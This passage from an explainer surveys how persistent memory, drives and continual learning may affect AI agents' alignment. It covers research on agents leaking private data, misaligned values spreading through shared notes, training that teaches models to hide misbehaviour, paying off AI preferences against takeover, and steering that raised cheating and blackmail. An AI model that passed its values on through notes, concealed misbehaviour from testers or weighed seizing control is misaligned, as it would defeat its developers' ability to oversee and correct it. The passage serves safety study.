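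A shrinking budget usually pushes the other way, towards doing less. Digital Trends reports that the tasks a Dot runs through Codex or ChatGPT Work count towards the user's limits, while conversations with it do not. Nothing in a monitoring task limits how much it uses, so the budget may be the only thing that stops it. Unlike an animal's energy, an agent's budget is untouched by a month of inactivity, and it usually renews on a fixed date whatever the agent has achieved. An agent could use up its budget by working, but it could earn more only if its operator granted more in return for results.

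### A lifelong stream of experience

All of these pressures come from outside the model, and the model doesn't learn from them. In the fullest version of continuous operation, the model would learn as it runs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, propose that agents should learn from a single stream of experience that continues for years. They argue that today's language models mostly deal in short exchanges, carry little from one to the next, and aim only at results within the current one. People and animals, by contrast, live in one ongoing stream, adapt as they go, and pursue long-term goals.

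"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of a health agent connected to a person's wearable devices. Over many months, it would track the person's sleep, activity and eating, give advice, and adjust its approach according to what had helped. Its reward would come from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, whereas most current training relies on people's judgments of the model's answers. An action could be worth taking even if it brought no benefit for weeks.

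A sceptic could object that the stream is only a new description of an always-on agent. The shop agent already has a series of sessions joined by an inbox, notes and timers, and calling that series a stream doesn't give the agent any experience of the hours in between.

The gaps remain, but the stream changes what the agent learns from them. Suppose that four messages arrive every hour for eight hours and that the agent clears all of them whenever it wakes. If training deducts a point for each message it finds waiting, the agent loses 32 points whether it wakes every hour or once at the end, so it has no reason to wake sooner. If training deducts a point for every hour that each message waits, the agent loses about 16 points by waking hourly and about 128 by waking once at the end. An agent trained the second way would learn to schedule earlier wake-ups, as long as each run used few resources,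 even though it would still compute nothing while asleep.

Whether such an agent acquired anything like a drive would depend on which measurement it was rewarded for. Sleep has a natural set point, so a health agent rewarded for keeping someone near eight hours a night would have less to do as the person approached it. Step counts have no such point, so an agent rewarded for every additional step would keep urging its owner to walk more, even after a twenty-kilometre walk.

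## Would a motive that lasts make AI systems more dangerous?

An agent can become less safe as its memory fills up even if its motives never change. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and family history. When another diabetic patient later asks about medication, the assistant includes details from the first patient's records in its reply, although it has acquired no new goal and nobody has attacked it. In the paper's tests, agents with memory consistently committed more such violations than agents without it, and the rate tended to rise as ordinary memories accumulated.

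Several writers argue that carried state can also change what an agent pursues. That would affect its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers and users intend. Their arguments require different things to last, in most cases a belief or a goal rather than a drive.

### Beliefs that change what a goal covers

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can effectively change an agent's aims while its weights and instructions stay the same. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.) He expects agents to get memory because a worker who could never learn on the job would be hard to employ. An agent's beliefs about the world affect how it applies its goals, so a new belief can change which actions a goal supports. A child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals may become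 a vegetarian without caring any more about animals. Herd imagines an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and saves that conclusion to memory.

The shop agent could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose its instructions tell it to be honest with customers. During a dispute, it decides that resellers are competitors, not customers, and writes this in its notes. In later sessions, it may mislead resellers while still following the instruction as it understands it.

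None of this involves a drive, because the saved belief has its full effect the first time a session reads it and lasts until someone corrects the note or a session learns that the belief is false.

Herd accepts that most of what an agent learns will only help it pursue the same goals more effectively. His evidence for the harmful cases is thin, consisting mainly of reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly with the help of a memory feature. He has not examined these reports closely. He suggests testing the idea with simple agents in text-based environments.

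Goals fixed in the weights may keep an agent from being swayed by what it reads. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models on three pairs of competing values. The agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations tended to increase as arguments for the competing value built up in the context. Strongly trained values can therefore protect an agent from a bad belief in its notes, but they can also lead it away from what its user asked for. A memory store full of one-sided arguments could make that departure worse.

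### Conclusions that outlast the session

An agent can also save conclusions about its own goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that capable agents will sometimes reflect on what they are trying to achieve, because their goals conflict or because it is unclear what humans want. Developers may want them to do this. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the model's intended character, Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. Without persistent memory, an agent would lose its conclusions at the reset. If many copies share a memory, the conclusions from one session reach all of them.

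The post is mainly about value systematisation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about maximising total welfare. The process can lead to more concern for animals, or to the view that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering.

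An example shows how much saving a decision can matter. Suppose the owner tells the shop agent both to be honest and to maximise sales, and these instructions conflict once in every session. When it decides afresh, the agent puts sales first one time in ten. Suppose it also writes down any decision to put sales first, because this seems like a useful discovery, but doesn't record decisions to stay honest. Later sessions follow the note if there is one, so the chance that sales come first in session n is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

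| Session | No memory | Saves only the decision to put sales first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 22 | 10% | 90% |

Over 100 sessions, the agent puts sales ahead of honesty about 10 times without memory and about 91 times with a memory that records only decisions to put sales first. If it recorded both kinds of decision, the first would determine all later ones, and nine times out of ten the agent would put honesty first permanently. The result depends as much on which decisions the agent thinks are worth recording as on what it decides.

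The last column shows the chance that the note exists, which rises as a drive would. But the note stays the same strength after the agent writes it, so this argument doesn't require a drive.

A quantity that builds up over time could still determine when an agent reflects. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation for studying how agents' identities change, each agent has an editable profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The agent can revise this profile only during reflection, which is triggered by a running total of importance ratings, as in Generative Agents. The model then either edits the profile or leaves it unchanged. Each agent sees its original profile beside the current one, and the paper acknowledges that this may suggest to the model that change is expected.

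Reflection could equally well strengthen good values. Herd thinks that an agent reflecting on its values may move towards a coherent and stable set, for better or worse, and that the outcome is hard to predict from the starting point. The nearest experimental evidence comes from training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that teach a model to give similar answers to related inputs. They used 108 open models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave in various ways. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Such training changes a model's weights and involves no deliberation, so it is only a rough guide to reflection, but the results show that greater consistency can strengthen a bad tendency as well as weaken one.

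### Selection among stored motives

In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen explains why harmful values might come to outnumber harmless ones in a shared memory. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that make later sessions share its values. An agent that only wants to finish today's task does not. Notes that carry influence-seeking values should therefore spread faster, and Mallen thinks many such values are dangerous. In his example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but sometimes it leaves a note to persuade later copies. Over a long deployment, such notes could turn an occasional objection into a consistent motive.

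Suppose 1 per cent of the notes in a shared store express such values, and sessions copy those notes forward 1.5 times as often as other notes. They would make up about 37 per cent of the store after 10 rounds of copying and about 97 per cent after 20. If sessions copied all notes equally often, the share would stay at 1 per cent.

This process requires state that carries over between sessions, because a reset would remove the motive before it could spread. Selection can act on notes only if training rewards their effects over several sessions, if sessions copy some notes more than others, or if people choose which memory stores to keep. For example, suppose a company has 20 shops, each with its own agent and notes. Every month, it replaces the notes in the ten shops with the lowest sales with copies from the other ten. If pestering customers raises sales, notes that encourage pestering will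 spread, even if neither the company nor any agent intends it.

In this argument, an influence-seeking value is a goal about the future, and it doesn't have to rise and fall the way a drive does. A drive that subsides gives an agent less reason to recruit later sessions. Once the checkout works, for example, the shop agent gains nothing by leaving notes about it. But while a need is unmet, an agent does have a reason to pass it on to later sessions.

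Mallen called the risk speculative in May 2025 because there were no clear examples. Experiments have since demonstrated parts of it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give a model a harmful or unwanted aim that it could not act on in its session, then passed its memory to a fresh session with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task. Pooled across ten models, the later session carried out the aim in 58 per cent of runs when the first session's prompt spelled it out. That prompt could also hint at carrying the aim forward, so the 18 per cent rate for prompts that described only values is more informative. The later session never carried out such an aim when the first session's prompt was neutral.

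Some of these notes still had an effect after 100 unrelated sessions, though the goals did not get stronger with the delay. In other cases, a later session recognised the note as suspect and rejected it. Das and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that produced the behaviour and arranged the opportunity for the later session to act. Their figures therefore show that a stored goal can pass between sessions, but not how often agents would form one.

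*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used selection in studying ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, including in teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans, and they spread through messages and through memory files that survive when an agent loses its context. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite a pool of them over successive generations and scored each by how many agents took up the idea. The experimenters therefore set up both the copying and the selection. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. The researchers conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

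Some tendencies don't spread from one agent to another. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that a bias about answer length reached later agents through a shared memory store even when consolidation was perfect, but a bias towards authority did not spread in 15 controlled runs.

People can interrupt the process as long as the memory consists of text. Mallen notes that an AI that was not badly misaligned at the start can almost always return to its initial state. Developers can also split the memory into separate stores or delete it periodically, though this loses useful knowledge. Reading the notes helps but isn't enough. When Das and colleagues had another model check each note before saving it, unwanted aims succeeded about half as often, and those phrased as ordinary policies were the hardest to catch. Some aims still got through in ordinary files after the team removed the memory tool.

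Copies of a model also share the goals in their weights, even without notes. If those goals are harmful, wiping the memory won't remove them, and memory adds less danger than it seems to. If the goals are good, each new session applies them to the notes it inherits, which may be why some sessions rejected theirs.

### Whether misalignment accumulates over repeated changes

Developers also modify the model itself, and Mallen's later Redwood Research post, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), describes how this could make matters worse. It discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an AI called Alex wants reward and approval and sometimes misbehaves to get them. Its developers catch some of the misbehaviour and train against it, which produces a version better at avoiding whatever they would notice. Mallen calls this a ratchet. After enough rounds,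 the developers see no misbehaviour, although the motive is still there.

Suppose a model has 100 harmful tendencies and testers can see 90 of them. Each round of training removes nine tenths of the visible ones and one tenth of the hidden ones.

| Rounds of training | Visible | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99% |

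The total falls from 100 to about 7, so in this version misalignment shrinks but becomes harder to see. The total grows only if training also turns visible tendencies into hidden ones or strengthens the hidden ones, as it does in Alex's case. The main dispute is whether real training does this. The motive has to survive from one version of the weights to the next, but it doesn't have to build up when unmet, so a fixed desire for reward is enough.

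Ordinary updates can also weaken a model's safety training without selecting for anything. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even training on harmless data can do this, so each round of customisation carries some risk. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which training on a series of new tasks eroded safety and the ability to follow instructions, though it also reports that some of the loss measured in such studies is recoverable. This erosion differs from a growing motive, because an agent with weaker restraints may act more recklessly on a desire that is no stronger than before.

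Gradual drift in behaviour raises the same question about accumulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines alignment drift as a slow departure from intended behaviour in which no single step looks abnormal. It cites simulations in which behaviour had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure it treats as accurate only to an order of magnitude. By contrast, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift within long conversations settled at a stable level, and that reminders of the goal lowered that level.

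How far an agent drifts depends on whether anything pulls it back. Suppose that each interaction moves an agent's behaviour by a random step with a typical size of 1. If nothing pulls it back, its typical distance from the starting point after 1,000 interactions is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If the agent also loses a tenth of its distance at each step, as the motive in the earlier worked example did, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3. In a conversation, reminders and the fixed weights can pull the agent back. When the weights drift, the point they pull the agent back to moves too, so stable behaviour in conversations is weak evidence that agents that learn by changing their weights will also be stable.

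### Motives that can be satisfied

A drive may be safer than a goal with no limit because satisfying it brings a limited gain. Suppose an agent's drive equals the square of its shortfall, as in the snack example. A forbidden shortcut has a 90 per cent chance of closing the whole shortfall and a 10 per cent chance of getting the agent caught, in which case it loses 50 points.

| Shortfall | Gain if the shortcut works | Average result |
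|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 100 | +85 |
| 4 units | 16 | +9.4 |
| 1 unit | 1 | −4.1 |
| None | 0 | −5 |

The shortcut is attractive to the agent when its need is great, but not worthwhile when the need is nearly met. For an agent that tries to make as many sales as possible, a shortcut that brings in 100 points' worth of sales is as attractive on the best day of the year as on the worst.

Mallen makes a similar comparison with hunger, which didn't evolve to make people good but is compatible with being good. Most people would lie or steal for food only if they could not otherwise eat, so societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly. He proposes that developers likewise satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when this is easy to do, provided that they don't catch the system behaving dangerously. For example, if a model seeks high scores, developers can simply give it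 a high score.

Developers would find out how much is enough by looking for a guaranteed payment that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of the outcome it wants most among those that are cheap to provide. In theory, an AI whose unintended preferences are all cheap to satisfy would then try to seize control only if its estimated chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. That threshold is about 94 per cent if the AI is 95 per cent confident and about 50 per cent if it is only half confident, so the scheme depends heavily on the AI's trust in the developers.

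The biggest danger is that satisfying the motives that are easy to satisfy may leave worse ones to guide what an AI does. In Mallen's simplified case, 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 per cent is harmful ambition. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the harmful ambition determines most of what the AI does. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, although developers can test for that.

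Finding out what an AI wants is difficult too. When Mallen tried his method on Claude Opus 4.6, it mostly denied having preferences. In one run, it wrote, "I don't experience a persistent want for charity donations, praise, or money between turns." Mallen doesn't know how far to trust such answers. The method also assumes that the AI's wants arise separately in each task. If the AI wanted the same lasting thing in every session, such as permanent storage of its weights, developers could not run honest repeated trials, because they would either store the weights for all sessions or for none.

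Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) makes a related proposal: before reinforcement learning, give a model a relatively harmless motive that can be satisfied. Training that accidentally rewards cheating would then strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. After training, developers could neutralise the motive by satisfying it.

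These proposals concern preferences that are easy to satisfy, which don't necessarily grow when unmet. A drive does grow, so its safety depends on someone continuing to satisfy it. Suppose the shop agent's "checkout broken" number falls only when a payment goes through. The agent then has most reason to take shortcuts in the month when the owner is away and can't grant access. Steering Claude towards desperation made cheating and blackmail more common, which suggests that an unmet need could have similar effects. A motive that has a limit may therefore be as dangerous as an unlimited one when nobody can satisfy it.

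### What testing before release can cover

Before release, developers test a model in many scenarios, usually in fresh sessions. These tests are a reasonable sample of later use if the model resets between sessions. The behaviour of an agent with months of memory also depends on its notes, which don't exist when developers run the tests. If each of 30 facts might or might not be in the notes, there are more than a billion possible sets of notes. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the page for a 2025 keynote talk, says more generally that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

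Testers can fill a memory with invented notes, but they will struggle to reproduce how real notes form. Each note can depend on the one before, like the shop agent's count of refusals, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers are unlikely to recreate months of such linked notes before release. Mallen adds that they also can't reproduce the selection that determines which notes survive in a deployment much larger than any testing budget allows.

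Watching an agent over time can also mislead. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, as it approached its collapse in 2001. Violations increased whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The team therefore froze copies of the memory after different numbers of tasks and gave each copy the same requests, without saving the results to memory. Shuffling the earlier tasks suggested that the contents of the memory mattered more than the order in which they accumulated. Testing an agent with invented notes that have the right contents could therefore reveal many failures of this kind, though probably fewer of those in which each note responds to the last.

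Agents also change in ways that a single test can miss. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that operators replace the model behind a memory or move the memory elsewhere, while existing benchmarks assume that the agent's memory system stays the same throughout a test. Weight updates can also change how safe a model is. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a small Llama model that became much less safe after a single update on harmless data. This shows that passing a test of outward behaviour can't guarantee safety after an update, though ordinary models may not be this fragile, because the researchers deliberately trained this one to be.

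Menon and colleagues recommend long simulations before release. Developers can also repeat their tests during deployment, but this takes money and staff who may already be testing the next model. If the memory is text, they can more simply delete the notes and return to the version they tested. Memory can help with supervision, because an honest agent that remembers its past actions can explain them better.

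Shkolnikov argues that an explicit drive would make supervision easier. In current agents, the influences that keep a task going are scattered across prompts, schedules, memories and retry rules. An explicit drive would be one component that operators could follow from task to task. He doesn't claim that this would make an agent safe, and he would keep permissions outside the drive so that it could not extend its own authority. How much of a motive an operator can see and undo depends on where it is in the system.

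| | Location of the motive | How it grows | How it ends | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting model | Fixed goals in the weights; anything that builds up, in the session's text | Only within a session, as failures or habits fill the context | Build-up ends with the session; fixed goals remain | Anyone with the transcript; researchers can examine the weights, but only partly |
| Memory store | Notes outside the model | Sessions add to the notes, or consolidation rewrites them | Someone, or some program, corrects or deletes the notes; meeting the need isn't enough | Anyone with access to the files, if they are in plain text |
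| Need variable | A number in the harness | A fixed rule raises it while the need is unmet | The rule lowers it when the need is met, or an operator resets it | The operator can read the number and the rule, but has to test how the model responds |
| Weight updates | Spread across the weights | Updates reinforce it | Further training weakens it, or a rollback removes it | Researchers with access to the weights, and only partly |
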